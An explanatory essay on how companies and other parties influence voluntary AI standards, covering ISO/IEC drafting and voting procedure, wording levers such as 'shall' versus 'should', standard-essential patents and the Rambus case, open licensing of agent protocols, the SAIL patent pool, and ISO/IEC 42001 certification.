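# How companies and other interested parties shape voluntary AI safety standards

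## How a voluntary standard is written and who can change its text

A voluntary standard is a published document of agreed requirements or guidance that nobody has a legal duty to follow unless a law, a contract or a buyer creates one. Standards set the dimensions of shipping containers, the format of web pages and the way a company protects its information. AI standards so far deal mostly with vocabulary, risk management and how companies manage their AI work, and less often with how to test a model. Committees write most standards. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, describes the main bodies as led by industry and driven by consensus, so the firms a standard applies to usually help to write it. Their knowledge of the systems is a good reason to include them, but they also have a financial interest in the standard's wording.

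The wording of a voluntary standard matters because following it can become compulsory. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run the best-established international committee on AI standards. In their common drafting rules, ISO/IEC (2021) state that a standard imposes no obligation by itself, but that legislation or a contract can create one by referring to it. Lawmakers often do this. Hadfield and Clark (2026) observe in *Regulatory Markets* that almost all government efforts to regulate AI have relied on standards organisations outside government (Clark works at the AI developer Anthropic). In the European Union, the European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to support a law. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited such a standard, a company that follows it gets a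 presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take its product to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care can look at what the industry's standard recommended, and an insurer can ask for a certificate before it writes a policy. A large enough buyer can push a whole supply chain to get certified. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, doubt that this will work as well for AI, because many different sectors buy the same models and no single customer dominates.

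### Three settings

A single firm can set a standard by selling enough of its product. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for computing on its chips. Most standards, though, are developed collectively, and for AI this happens in three rather different places.

Formal standards bodies work through national delegations. In ISO and IEC, each country has a national body, which joins a committee either as a participating member, with a duty to vote, or as an observer. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating and 25 observing countries on the joint AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which produced ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance document on managing AI risk. Each country has one vote. Companies have no vote, but their employees sit on the national committees that decide how a country votes and in the working groups that draft the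 standards.

A consortium is a group of companies or other members that writes specifications under its own rules. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, publishes benchmarks for the performance and safety of AI models. A company could use these benchmarks to do the testing that a more general standard calls for. Mueller and Yoo point out that such bodies differ in who may join, who sets the agenda, how members vote and how intellectual property is handled, and that all of these affect the text.

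The narrowest setting is a group made up only of developers, such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the most capable general-purpose models. The Forum issues technical reports on safety practice. Roberts and Ziosi class it with the consortia, and say that documents from both kinds of group often work like formal standards in practice. However, customers, smaller firms and critics cannot object to a draft as members, though they can read the Forum's reports and write to its members.

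The 50 standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal standards bodies. Railways need a common gauge to function, but AI companies need very little from each other technically, so they have less reason to spend years learning ISO procedure when they can work through a faster group.

### From proposal to revision

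ISO and IEC publish their procedure in more detail than most standards bodies, and many other bodies work in a broadly similar order. In May, ISO (2026) told its committees that a single edition of the rules, aligned with IEC's, would appear on 1 July 2026. The new edition also replaces the separate supplement used by JTC 1, the two organisations' joint committee for information technology, which includes the AI committee. The steps below follow ISO/IEC (2026).

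A standard begins with a proposal. A company cannot submit one in its own name, but a national body, another committee, the committee's own secretariat, or the top management of ISO or IEC can. So can a "category A liaison", a non-profit membership organisation that the committee has admitted by a two-thirds vote. An international trade association can qualify as one. The proposer names a project leader and should make every effort to supply a first working draft. This is probably the easiest time to shape a standard, because everyone afterwards argues about an existing text, but somebody has to pay for the weeks of drafting. Countries then vote, normally over 12 weeks. The proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and on a committee as large as the AI one, at least five of them must also promise experts.

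Next, a working group of experts appointed by countries and liaison organisations writes the working draft. Formally, a country's experts act in a personal capacity, whoever pays their salary. The group works by consensus, with no fixed time for reaching it, and a guest who has not been appointed may attend at most two meetings. Governments take part as well as firms. Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* that the European Commission joined working-group discussions on AI standards in Europe, especially on fundamental rights, which the Commission described as an exception.

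Most of the expense falls in this stage. ISO/IEC list the kinds of cost (national bodies' spending, the Geneva offices, travel, experts' time) but give no figures. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. The 80 is surely a bit exaggerated, but if both figures were literal, they would come to 11,520 hours against 720 over a three-year project with 48 working weeks a year. Another interviewee thought a newcomer needs more than 18 months, over half of such a project, to become comfortable with the process.

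When the group is satisfied with the draft, it goes to the whole committee for comment for eight to 16 weeks. Countries and liaison organisations may comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus. ISO/IEC define this as general agreement, reached through a process that tries to reconcile the arguments, in which no important part of the affected interests maintains an objection on a point of substance. Much depends on what counts as an "important part", which the committee's leadership decides case by case. Unanimity isn't required, so objectors have no veto, but they have a right to be heard and can appeal. Some US bodies also cap the share of a committee that any one interest may hold, whereas ISO and IEC ask each national body to take account of all relevant interests in its own country.

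National bodies then vote on the draft. At the enquiry stage, all of them have 12 weeks to vote, whether or not they are on the committee. Approval requires yes votes from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If the 45 participating countries were the only voters, 12 noes would block a draft. Abstentions do not count, so if 20 of the 45 abstain, seven noes are enough to block it, and fewer yes votes are needed for approval. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that countries of the Global South often abstain, which gives the large northern delegations more weight than the one-country, one-vote rule suggests. A no vote counts only if it comes with technical comments, so a country with a moral objection has to express it in technical terms.

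The final vote lasts six weeks, with the same thresholds and no technical changes allowed. A draft that passed the enquiry without needing technical changes skips this vote. Publication should follow within six weeks. At their default lengths, the ballots and the comment period add up to 38 weeks, not counting drafting, and the interviewees put the whole process at 18, 24 or 36 months. Fort notes that most ISO and IEC standards are behind a paywall, since sales help to fund the organisations.

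The committee can agree to revise a standard at any time. It must confirm, revise or withdraw a first edition within five years, and each confirmation can add up to 12 more years. Those who prefer the current text can therefore keep it as long as there is little interest in revising it.

A committee can move faster by adopting an outside organisation's document as a Publicly Available Specification, which needs a simple majority in an eight-week ballot and lasts at most six years. Roberts and Ziosi warn that fast routes like this one bring less scrutiny and more risk of corporate capture, though they still consider them slow compared with AI development.

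### Seven ways to change what a text requires

Few changes to a standard look dramatic in the minutes. Hennessy and Mügge describe committee experts negotiating everything from scope and key definitions to content, and the main moves are these:

- Scope. The opening clause fixes what the document covers. If it leaves out models that a company uses only internally, every later requirement passes them by. Widening the scope afterwards takes a two-thirds vote.
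- Definitions. These govern how a reader must interpret each term. One ISO/IEC report on bias in AI treats bias as a special case of an accuracy problem and does not deal directly with fairness, and a good part of the argument is over once a committee has accepted that.
- The verb. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a company must meet if it wants to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation. KAN (2015), a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, urged committees to choose between such verbs carefully, because a loose choice leaves users uncertain about what they must do.
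- Placement. A committee can move a sentence out of the requirements into an informative annex or a note. Standard Norge's *Å skrive en standard* (2020), a set of training slides from the Norwegian standards body, files informative material under things that are nice to know.
- Process or outcome. The ISO/IEC drafting rules prefer performance to design: a table should pass a strength test, and how many legs it has is the maker's business. Management-system standards go the other way and specify how an organisation must run a process. The drafting rules also allow only requirements that someone can verify objectively, so anybody who persuades the committee that no good test exists can get an outcome requirement struck out.
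- Thresholds. A number for computing power, company size or error rate settles who has to comply and how hard it is.
- Delay. Two participating countries can force a meeting by disagreeing with the secretariat's plan for a draft. A project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months lapses, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. Much delay is innocent, and interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that newcomers often reopened points on which the others had nearly agreed.

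### An invented clause and four edits

Suppose a working group is considering a draft clause that reads, "An outside evaluator shall test the model before release." In this hypothetical example, a large developer has annual revenue of $10 billion, a compliance office and several hundred safety staff, while a small one has annual revenue of $5 million and 12 employees. An outside test costs $200,000, which is 0.002% of the large firm's revenue and 4% of the small firm's. The clause would therefore burden the small firm far more, even before anyone changed its wording.

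If the standard says "An outside evaluator should test the model before release" instead of "shall test", both firms can skip the test and still claim to follow the standard. The large developer may still test most of the time, since it already has evaluators under contract, but it can now leave the test out when a rival is about to launch. The small developer saves the 4% it would have spent on the test. However, its certificate no longer shows a hospital that its model went through the same kind of check as the large developer's, so the hospital will probably choose the developer it already knows.

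An edit to a standard's definitions can weaken a requirement without changing the clause that contains it. For example, a clause might say that developers "shall" use an outside evaluator, and an edit might define that as a "person or group that took no part in developing the model." A large developer can then pick a team from another department, but a small developer whose 12 employees all worked on the model still has to hire somebody. The edit removes most of the burden for the large developer and none for the small one, and a reader who looks only at the clause will not notice.

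Suppose an edit replaces a requirement to test a model with "The developer shall maintain a procedure for deciding whether the model needs outside evaluation before release." Neither a large developer nor a small one then has to test anything. The large developer already has such a procedure, or its lawyers can write one in a week. The small developer spends some days on paperwork and pays an auditor to review it, which is cheaper than testing but provides no information about the model. There can be a legitimate reason for this edit. If nobody agrees on how to test for a given danger, "shall test" lets an evaluator do almost anything, while an auditor can at least check that a procedure exists. For roughly this reason, Roberts and Ziosi recommend that formal bodies concentrate on higher-level process standards and leave detailed test methods to faster groups.

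*"An accredited outside evaluator with full access to the model shall test every version for at least 60 days before release."* This version of the clause is stricter. If each test now costs $1.5 million, that is 0.015% of revenue for the large developer and 30% for the small one. The small developer must also wait two months before it can sell each update. It may give up building models and become a customer of the large developer. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it is why firms sometimes lobby for tough rules. The public may well be safer under this version. A large developer that argues for it may sincerely believe so, but it profits whether or not it does.

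### Capture, and what would count as evidence of it

Capture means that a rule-making body repeatedly serves the firms under its rules at the expense of its public purpose because those firms worked to bring that about. A weak clause is therefore not enough to show capture, since there is an honest case for the procedure edit, and a strict clause does not rule capture out.

Mueller and Yoo, who argue that private standards are the best available way to govern AI, list industry capture among the weaknesses but think a well-designed process can manage it. They acknowledge that the people with the deepest expertise often have interests that diverge from the public's, while those best placed to speak for the public's values tend to lack the technical fluency to draft. Hadfield and Clark are more concerned. They think many of the decisions in AI rules are choices about values, such as how much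 risk to accept for how much benefit, and that leaving those to industry creates a "democratic deficit" however good the experts are. The disagreement is largely about how much of a given standard is technical. Nearly all of a standard for plugs is, but much less of a standard for when a model is safe enough to release, so the case for deferring to industry expertise is weaker there.

The word "influence" is often used for three things that need to be separated when judging a particular case. Presence means that a company's people took part as members, convenors or commenters. Influence means that others took the company's view into account and perhaps shifted their own. Changed content means that the published text differs from what it would have been without the company. With the invented clause, attendance lists would show that the large developer's employee came to 20 meetings, and minutes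 might show that the group spent an afternoon on her paper about evaluators. The evidence for changed content would be the drafts before and after, her written comment proposing the looser definition, and some sign that nobody else was asking for it. Even then, the group might have adopted that definition without her.

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that certain large technology companies have significant influence, partly because they place experts on several national committees at once. These accounts come from people close to the work, some of whom have a stake in how it looks, and the paper does not compare drafts to see what changed. Better evidence exists in the report that the committee's secretariat must send the national bodies after each enquiry vote, which includes every comment and the secretariat's observation on it. But Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data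 on how standards are developed, and for many institutions not even a list of who proposed a standard and who drafted it.

A company can also influence a text without attending the committee's meetings. The document may contain the company's wording if a trade association it funds supplied the first working draft, or if the committee adopted a consortium's specification through a shortened procedure.

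## Patents in technical standards, from mobile phones to AI protocols

A standard-essential patent covers technology that anyone following a standard has to use. The usual examples come from mobile phones, which must share radio channels in exactly the way the standard describes. If a company holds a patent on part of that method, every phone maker needs a licence from it. An essential patent can therefore earn a royalty on every device sold, while a firm's gain from a loosely worded testing clause is hard to measure in money.

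According to *Patents in Standards and Innovation* (Kang, 2014), a thesis on mobile phone standards, a company that owns a patent required by a standard can seek licence fees from anyone who implements the standard, because doing so without a licence infringes the patent. An owner that also makes phones can swap licences with its rivals and pay them less. Companies without such patents try to buy them. A group that included Apple and Microsoft paid $4.5 billion for a large part of the patents of Nortel, a former Canadian telecoms firm. Google paid $12.5 billion for Motorola Mobility, mainly for its patents, according to many observers. Both purchases also included patents that no standard requires.

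### A royalty before and after the vote

In this invented example, a phone maker sells 10 million phones a year at $300 each and makes a $30 profit on each. A committee is choosing between two ways for phones to save power while they wait for a call. Another company has a patent on method A. Method B is free, but phones that use it need a battery that costs 40 cents more. Before the committee decides, the phone maker would pay at most 40 cents a phone for method A, or $4 million a year, because it could use B instead.

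The committee then writes method A into the standard. A phone that uses B no longer works on the network, so the phone maker must weigh the royalty against its whole $30 profit on each phone. The patent holder asks for 1% of the phone's price, which is $3 a phone, or $30 million a year. At most $4 million of that reflects the value of the invention, and at least $26 million comes from the committee's choice. Economists call this hold-up. If 14 other patent holders also ask for 1% each, the total is $45 a phone, and the phone maker must raise its prices or leave the business, a problem called royalty stacking.

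The size of a royalty also depends on the price the percentage applies to. Zheng, a legal scholar who compares how the United States, Europe and China treat essential patents, reports that Qualcomm licensed its patents to rival chip makers at 3% from 1999. It later refused to license rival chip makers and charged phone makers 5% of the price of the phone. On the invented $300 phone, 5% is $15. If the 3% applied to a $20 chip, it would be 60 cents.

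### What participants must reveal, and when

Standards bodies try to prevent hold-up with a patent disclosure duty and a promise to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Zheng cites a survey by the law professor Mark Lemley of 36 standards bodies with written policies on intellectual property, of which 24 imposed some duty to disclose, 29 required FRAND licensing and four required free licences.

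The patent rules that matter most for phones are those of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). 3GPP, the partnership that writes the mobile standards, has no patent rules of its own, and most of its participants join through ETSI and follow its rules. ETSI (2022) requires members to use "reasonable endeavours" to report essential patents "in a timely fashion", particularly while they are helping to develop the standard. A member that submits a technical proposal must also, in good faith, point out any of its patents that might become essential if the committee adopts the proposal. Members do not have to search their files, and the policy does not define "timely".

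Once ETSI learns of an essential patent, its Director-General asks the owner to give, within three months, an irrevocable written promise to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise is meant to bind later owners too. If the owner refuses before the standard is published, ETSI's General Assembly looks for an alternative technology, and if there isn't one, work on the standard stops. A refusal after publication is much harder to deal with, because companies have already built products to the standard and ETSI has to take their investment into account. The Assembly can still vote to have the standard rewritten to avoid the patent.

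ETSI's rules leave it unclear whether a patent application can be essential to a standard. Their definition of intellectual property includes applications, but their definition of "essential" depends on infringement, and nobody can infringe an application. *Disclosures of Essential Patents to SDOs*, an article on the legal site JD Supra, concludes that an application therefore cannot be essential under ETSI's wording. This matters because many inventions are still at the application stage while the committee is drafting the standard.

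The policy that ISO and IEC share with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, explicitly covers patent applications. ISO's council approved it in 2006, and it also applies to the international AI committee. Under the text that the ITU publishes, any participant "should" (ETSI's rule has "shall") draw attention "from the outset" to any known patent or pending application, including other people's. Guidelines from ITU (2018) explain that "from the outset" means as early as possible, which may be later than the first draft if the text is still vague. In ISO and IEC, the guidelines extend the duty to anyone who receives a draft. Committee chairs are to ask about patents at an appropriate time in each meeting and record the answers. Here too, nobody has to search for patents.

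The owner must then file a written declaration that it will license for free, license on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or do neither. If it chooses neither, the standard may not contain anything that depends on the patent. A free licence can still come with conditions other than payment. The committee may not take a position on whether a patent is valid or essential, or on the price of a licence. Neither policy requires participants to disclose who employs or pays them, so a consultant can comply without naming the client paying for the trip.

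The rules also lead companies to declare too many patents, because hiding a patent can bring penalties while declaring an irrelevant one carries very little risk. Zheng reports about 75,000 declared patent families in 2021, six times as many as a decade earlier. Zheng also cites studies that found that between 25% and 40% of the patents in ETSI's database were essential to the published standard, and as few as 15% for 5G. A phone maker can therefore use the database to see which companies may ask it for royalties, but not to work out how much it owes.

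FRAND also does not fix a price. The engineering body IEEE issued guidance on calculating FRAND rates in 2015, but patent holders and the US government criticised it heavily, and IEEE effectively withdrew it in 2022 (Zheng). Courts have had to work out rates themselves. They also disagree about whether an owner who has made the promise can still ask for an injunction, an order that stops the other firm's sales. Mossoff (2023), in *Patent Injunctions and the FRAND Commitment*, argues that ETSI's promise does not rule this out. In a dispute between Huawei and ZTE, the EU's top court took a middle position, requiring an owner to make a FRAND offer before seeking an injunction against a company that is willing to take a licence (Erixon, Guinea and Pandya, 2025, *The Proposed EU Regulation for Standard Essential Patents*).

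### Rambus and the memory-chip committee

The best-known fight over a disclosure duty concerned computer memory. It involved Rambus, a company that designs memory technology and licenses it to manufacturers. According to the federal appeals court in Washington in *Rambus Inc. v. F.T.C* (2008), Rambus filed a patent application in April 1990 with a 62-page description and 150 claims, which define what a patent covers. Rambus split the application into several and kept amending them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took the view that later claims would carry the 1990 date if they were sufficiently connected to the original invention.

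In February 1992 Rambus joined JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory-chip standards. JEDEC approved a standard in 1993, and Rambus later asserted patent rights over two features in it. In October 1995 a JEDEC committee surveyed its members on features for the next standard, including two more that Rambus would claim. Rambus attended its last meeting that December and resigned in June 1996. JEDEC adopted the new standard with all four features, and from 1999 Rambus told manufacturers they were infringing its patents. About 90% of memory production followed the JEDEC standards, so most manufacturers had little choice but to pay or go to court.

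The FTC sued Rambus in 2002. An administrative judge dismissed the case, but the commissioners reversed that decision in 2006. They found that JEDEC members expected one another to disclose relevant patents and applications and, less clearly, planned amendments to applications, and that Rambus had deliberately misled the committee. They concluded that if Rambus had been open, JEDEC would have either left its technologies out or demanded a promise of reasonable licence terms, but they could not establish which. They capped Rambus's royalties for three years at 0.25% for the older chips and 0.5% for the newer ones, and at zero after that. They based the rates on what the two sides would probably have agreed before JEDEC chose, as in the invented phone example.

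The appeals court set the orders aside in April 2008, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2009, as Tallman records. The commissioners had brought a monopolisation case, so they had to show harm to competition. The court assumed they would have succeeded if they had shown that disclosure would have led JEDEC to choose another technology. But if JEDEC would have chosen the same technology anyway, it would have lost only the chance to bargain for a lower price. Under Supreme Court precedent, a lawful monopolist does not break monopoly law merely by using deception to charge more. The commissioners had left both possibilities open, so their case failed.

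The court also doubted that Rambus had broken the rule. JEDEC's 1993 manual covered patents and pending patents but did not mention amendments a company had not yet filed. Both sides agreed that when Rambus attended its last JEDEC meeting, it held no patent essential to any JEDEC standard. Another appeals court had complained of "a staggering lack of defining details" in JEDEC's policy. Companies guard their patent plans as trade secrets, and the judges thought any duty to reveal them should be clearly written down.

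The judges reasoned in part that other technologies would have competed less if JEDEC had held Rambus to reasonable royalties, because high prices attract competitors. *Rambus Ruling Overturned*, a commentary on a website about standards, criticizes this as a startling misunderstanding. The judges would be right about an ordinary market, but a rival memory technology can't easily win customers when nine-tenths of production already follows a standard that leaves it out.

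No one disputed that Rambus attended JEDEC's meetings, but no one could show what standard JEDEC would have written if it had known about Rambus's patent interests. The FTC might have been able to answer that question if JEDEC had recorded how the alternatives compared at the time.

### Patents filed in the week before a meeting

Mobile phone standards are much better documented. Kang and Bekkers (2015), in *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards*, concluded that many companies apply for patents of low technical merit just before a meeting, then send the inventors to negotiate them into the standard. An earlier version of the study, in Kang's thesis, gives detailed figures. It covers 77 meetings, held between 1999 and 2010, of the 3GPP group responsible for the radio link in the 3G and 4G standards, attended by 939 people from 53 firms. Kang and Bekkers matched the meeting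 dates with the filing dates of patents that their owners later declared essential to the standards.

| Declared essential patents filed per week | Inventor attended meetings | Inventor's firm attended, inventor did not | Firm did not attend | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the seven days before a meeting | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 6.8 |
| During a meeting | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| At other times | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

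Inventors who went to the meetings filed more than three times as many of these patents per week just before a meeting as at quiet times. Inventors filed 520 patents in those 77 weeks, compared with about 200 expected at the quiet-time rate. The extra 320 are about 17% of the whole set. Firms that stayed away had a smaller peak during the meetings. Kang attributes this to firms reading the proposals online and filing patents on combinations of other people's ideas. He recounts an anecdote in which patent examiners received four identical filings from different firms on the same day.

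The second test covered 14,524 US patents and applications by people who had attended at least one meeting. Those filed in the week before a meeting had about 70% higher odds of being listed as essential than the rest, and this barely changed after the researchers controlled for citations and the size of the owner's portfolio. Filing during a meeting made no detectable difference. The researchers also counted how often later patents cited about 1,000 of the essential patents, as a rough measure of technical merit. Among inventors who attended, patents filed in the week before a meeting received significantly fewer citations than those filed in periods away from meetings. Filing just before meetings was most common among firms that attended often and among the dominant suppliers of the previous phone standard.

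Some of this peak must be a deadline effect. Engineers about to show an idea to dozens of competitors have good reason to file a patent application first, especially if a rival might soon file the same idea. The work they patent may also be useful. Layne-Farrar (2008) argues that participants have strong incentives to solve the specific problems of implementing a standard, so that it reaches the market quickly and works well. Such small practical fixes would probably attract fewer citations than a major invention but would still be worth having.

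The deadline doesn't so easily explain the higher chance of ending up on the essential list. Kang also recounts how the former director of a large company's research laboratory described the method at a conference. Staff went back to the hotel after a meeting, worked out how to combine what other participants had mentioned, and prepared patent applications straight away. The study does not prove that the content of the standards changed, since it relies on owners' declarations, which are often wrong, and does not compare successive drafts to see whether a simpler method lost out. It also covers only one family of standards. But filing dates come from public records, so they are better evidence than interviews about who seemed influential.

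Patent offices can make the practice harder even if standards bodies keep their rules the same. During the study period, examiners did not count documents from standards meetings as earlier publications that could defeat a patent. The European Patent Office has since begun working with standards bodies to include them. This should mostly affect firms that file on other people's proposals.

### The case that the harm is overstated

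Erixon, Guinea and Pandya, of the Brussels think tank ECIPE, deny that essential patents have caused the damage that critics expect. They wrote about a 2023 European Commission proposal, withdrawn in 2025, for a public register of essential patents and an official process for recommending royalties. They point out that the Commission never showed that royalty stacking was a real problem. Its impact assessment cited a study in which published maximum rates added up to 14.8% of the product's price, but there was no evidence that anybody paid that much. Many companies swap licences, and some users pay nothing.

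They add that 4G and 5G spread faster than electricity or running water did, and that quality-adjusted phone prices have fallen steadily. Lawsuits over essential patents are also fairly rare, at about 60 a year in Europe compared with roughly 330 over other patents. An opinion article, PYMNTS's *Standards Development and Innovation* (2025), goes further and dismisses two decades of complaints about excessive royalties as speculation.

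The missing evidence of stacking is a fair point, and it is a mistake to quote the sum of the advertised rates as a real cost. Falling prices are weaker evidence, because prices might have fallen further with lower royalties. The lawsuit figures could mean that licences are fair or that most phone makers can't afford to go to court. Zheng notes that a US trade commissioner cited two court cases in which judges awarded 1/150 and 1/500 of what the patent holders had sought. Both sides can use these cases, because the demands were far too high but the courts corrected them. The ECIPE paper's argument is also about royalties, which could be modest on average even if companies load a standard with unnecessary methods.

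Patents can also improve a standard. If companies couldn't earn anything from methods they contribute, some would keep their best work out of the committee. Rambus wrote in its resignation letter that its licence terms might not be consistent with those of standards bodies.

### Agent protocols, content provenance and SAIL

Patent law does not protect most of the organisational practices found in AI safety standards. The closest AI equivalent to a phone standard is an agent protocol, a set of rules by which AI systems exchange messages with tools or with one another. Programs must use the same message format to communicate under the protocol, so a patent on that format could be essential in the same sense as a patent on a radio signal.

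The companies behind the main protocols chose open licences. In 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside data and tools, under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone use and change the material for free but has no express patent clause. The project has since begun moving to the Apache License 2.0, which has one. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts MCP. In 2025, Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different suppliers work together, under the Apache licence and then handed it to the Linux Foundation.

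Under the Apache licence, everyone who contributes to the project grants a free patent licence for what they contributed. A user who sues over patents in the project loses that licence. These terms are more generous than FRAND and need no negotiation, but they bind only contributors. A company could follow the public discussion of how agents should prove their identity, contribute nothing, and file a patent on the method the project is about to adopt, much like the firms in Kang's study that read proposals from home. The licence would not protect users against that company.

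The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes a specification for attaching signed records to images, video and other files, so that people can check where a file came from and whether anyone has edited it. The specification's Creative Commons licence allows copying and adaptation with credit but expressly excludes patents, so a camera maker that wants to know its patent position has to look at the commitments C2PA's members made when they joined.

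The companies behind these projects evidently aren't seeking royalties above all. A firm that sells AI models gains when more tools work with them, and a fee would slow the protocol's adoption. The firm probably also gains from knowing early how the protocol will change, although that benefit is much harder to measure than a royalty.

In April 2026 the Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, announced a network whose members grant one another non-exclusive licences to patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft sit on SAIL's founding board. The patent attorneys Marks & Clerk describe the scope as deliberately narrow, leaving out patents on applications and hardware. According to the law firm CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), the licences also cover the software and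 services that support the models.

Marks & Clerk estimates that the pool contains more than 20,000 patents, while ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* gives a figure of over 33,000 that the companies have acquired and filed. MLex reports that the pool is modeled on the Open Invention Network, whose members agree not to use their patents against the Linux operating system and related software.

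Some commentators see SAIL as the start of an essential-patent market for AI, but CMS points out that the lack of a standards body is a large difference. Nobody has to build a model in a prescribed way for it to work with others, so a developer that can't get a licence may be able to use another method. A new phone maker can hold a patent owner to its FRAND promise without joining anything, but SAIL's licences run between members, and a small AI developer outside the pool has no comparable promise to rely on.

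## ISO/IEC 42001 and safety practices that cannot be patented

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known international standard for AI, and nobody collects a royalty on it. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023 as a management-system standard, so it does not set how safe or accurate an organisation's AI products must be. The patent holders who filled the committees for phone standards would gain little from a standard like this. Large technology companies have still placed experts on the committees behind it, for reasons that are harder to trace than royalties.

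### What the standard requires

India adopted the standard word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). To conform, a company must write an AI policy, set objectives, assess risks at planned intervals, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

Top management must assign responsibility and authority for making sure the system conforms to the standard and for reporting on its performance. One person can do both jobs.

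The company must also assess the risks of its AI systems. It first sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then analyses how each risk could affect the organisation, individuals and societies, compares the result with the criteria and chooses a treatment. A designated manager approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk, which the standard does not cap.

The third requirement is that a company document a plan for telling users of an AI system about incidents. This is one of 38 "controls" in an annex, and a company may leave out any of them if it gives its reasons in a document called a statement of applicability. Another control requires the company to document its duties to report information to other parties, but does not add new ones.

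Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications. It decides to accept a gap of up to five percentage points between the approval rates of equally creditworthy men and women. It measures and records a gap of four points, and the responsible manager signs. An auditor can object if the lender set no criterion or skipped the measurement. If the law forbids such a gap, the auditor can also ask why the lender ignored the law, because the standard requires a commitment to meet legal obligations. But the standard sets no maximum gap, so the auditor can't use it to reject the five-point limit as too high.

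The company also decides which of its activities the system covers. Microsoft, for example, says its audits cover Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.

### Who audits and certifies

ISO sells the standard but does not certify anyone. Private certification bodies audit companies, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, assesses whether certifiers are competent, impartial and consistent under the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for AI audits because, according to ISO, auditors need specialised knowledge. UKAS accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, in November 2025, and BSI (2025) announced the accreditation "against a backdrop of a growing audit market". Six other certifiers were in the same first group, and UKAS counted 12 more applicants.

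An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the Swiss certifier SQS lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to SQS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. The think tank CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the companies certified to the standard. Its article adds that the certificate confirms that a company has a process for managing risk, but does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

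A company chooses and pays its own certifier, which creates a conflict of interest. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had others re-check some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI certifiers may behave better than the auditors the factories hired, since accreditation exists to catch careless certifiers. But a judgement that a risk process is adequate is much harder to re-check than a pollution reading, which someone else can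 measure again.

### Who wrote it

The standard does not name the people who drafted it. The final draft that ISO/IEC (2023) put to a vote names only the committee, SC 42, and its secretariat, the US national body ANSI. An earlier copy from ISO/IEC also identifies the working group, WG 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee, lists Wael William Diab of the United States as SC 42's first chair. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists the standard among the committee's main achievements and includes thanks to the project teams and national bodies' experts, but does not identify their employers or the clauses they wrote.

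Some of the text came from outside the AI committee. ISO gives all its management-system standards the same clause numbers, headings, core definitions and much of the same wording, so a good part of ISO/IEC 42001 resembles the standards on quality and information security. The final draft, which went to a vote between 6 October and 1 December 2023, did not mention climate change in its opening clauses. Although ISO's rules allow no technical changes after the final vote, the published text requires an organisation to determine "whether climate change is a relevant issue". ISO added the same sentence to its existing management-system standards in February 2024, so it almost certainly came from ISO's central offices and not from an AI company.

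Readers can trace that sentence because both versions are available. Anything a company's expert proposed in the working group before the final draft would leave no public record.

### Why patent law mostly leaves these practices alone

In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court unanimously invalidated patents on a computerised way of reducing the risk that one party to a trade pays and the other cannot. Under the patented scheme, a third party kept shadow records of both sides' accounts and let through only the trades that both could afford. The Court first asked whether the patent claimed an abstract idea, and then whether anything else in the claim turned that idea into an inventive application. It found that using a go-between to reduce the risk of default was an abstract idea, because it was a long-standing business practice, and that running it on an ordinary computer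 added nothing inventive.

Those patents covered a method of managing risk, so the ruling applies fairly directly to AI risk management. A claim to "appointing a responsible officer, scoring the risks of a model and requiring approval above a given score" would very likely fail at the first step, and displaying the scores on a dashboard would not be enough to pass the second. A claim to incident reporting would face much the same problem. In *Electric Power Group v. Alstom* (2016), a federal appeals court rejected patents on monitoring a power grid because collecting, analysing and displaying information was an abstract idea.

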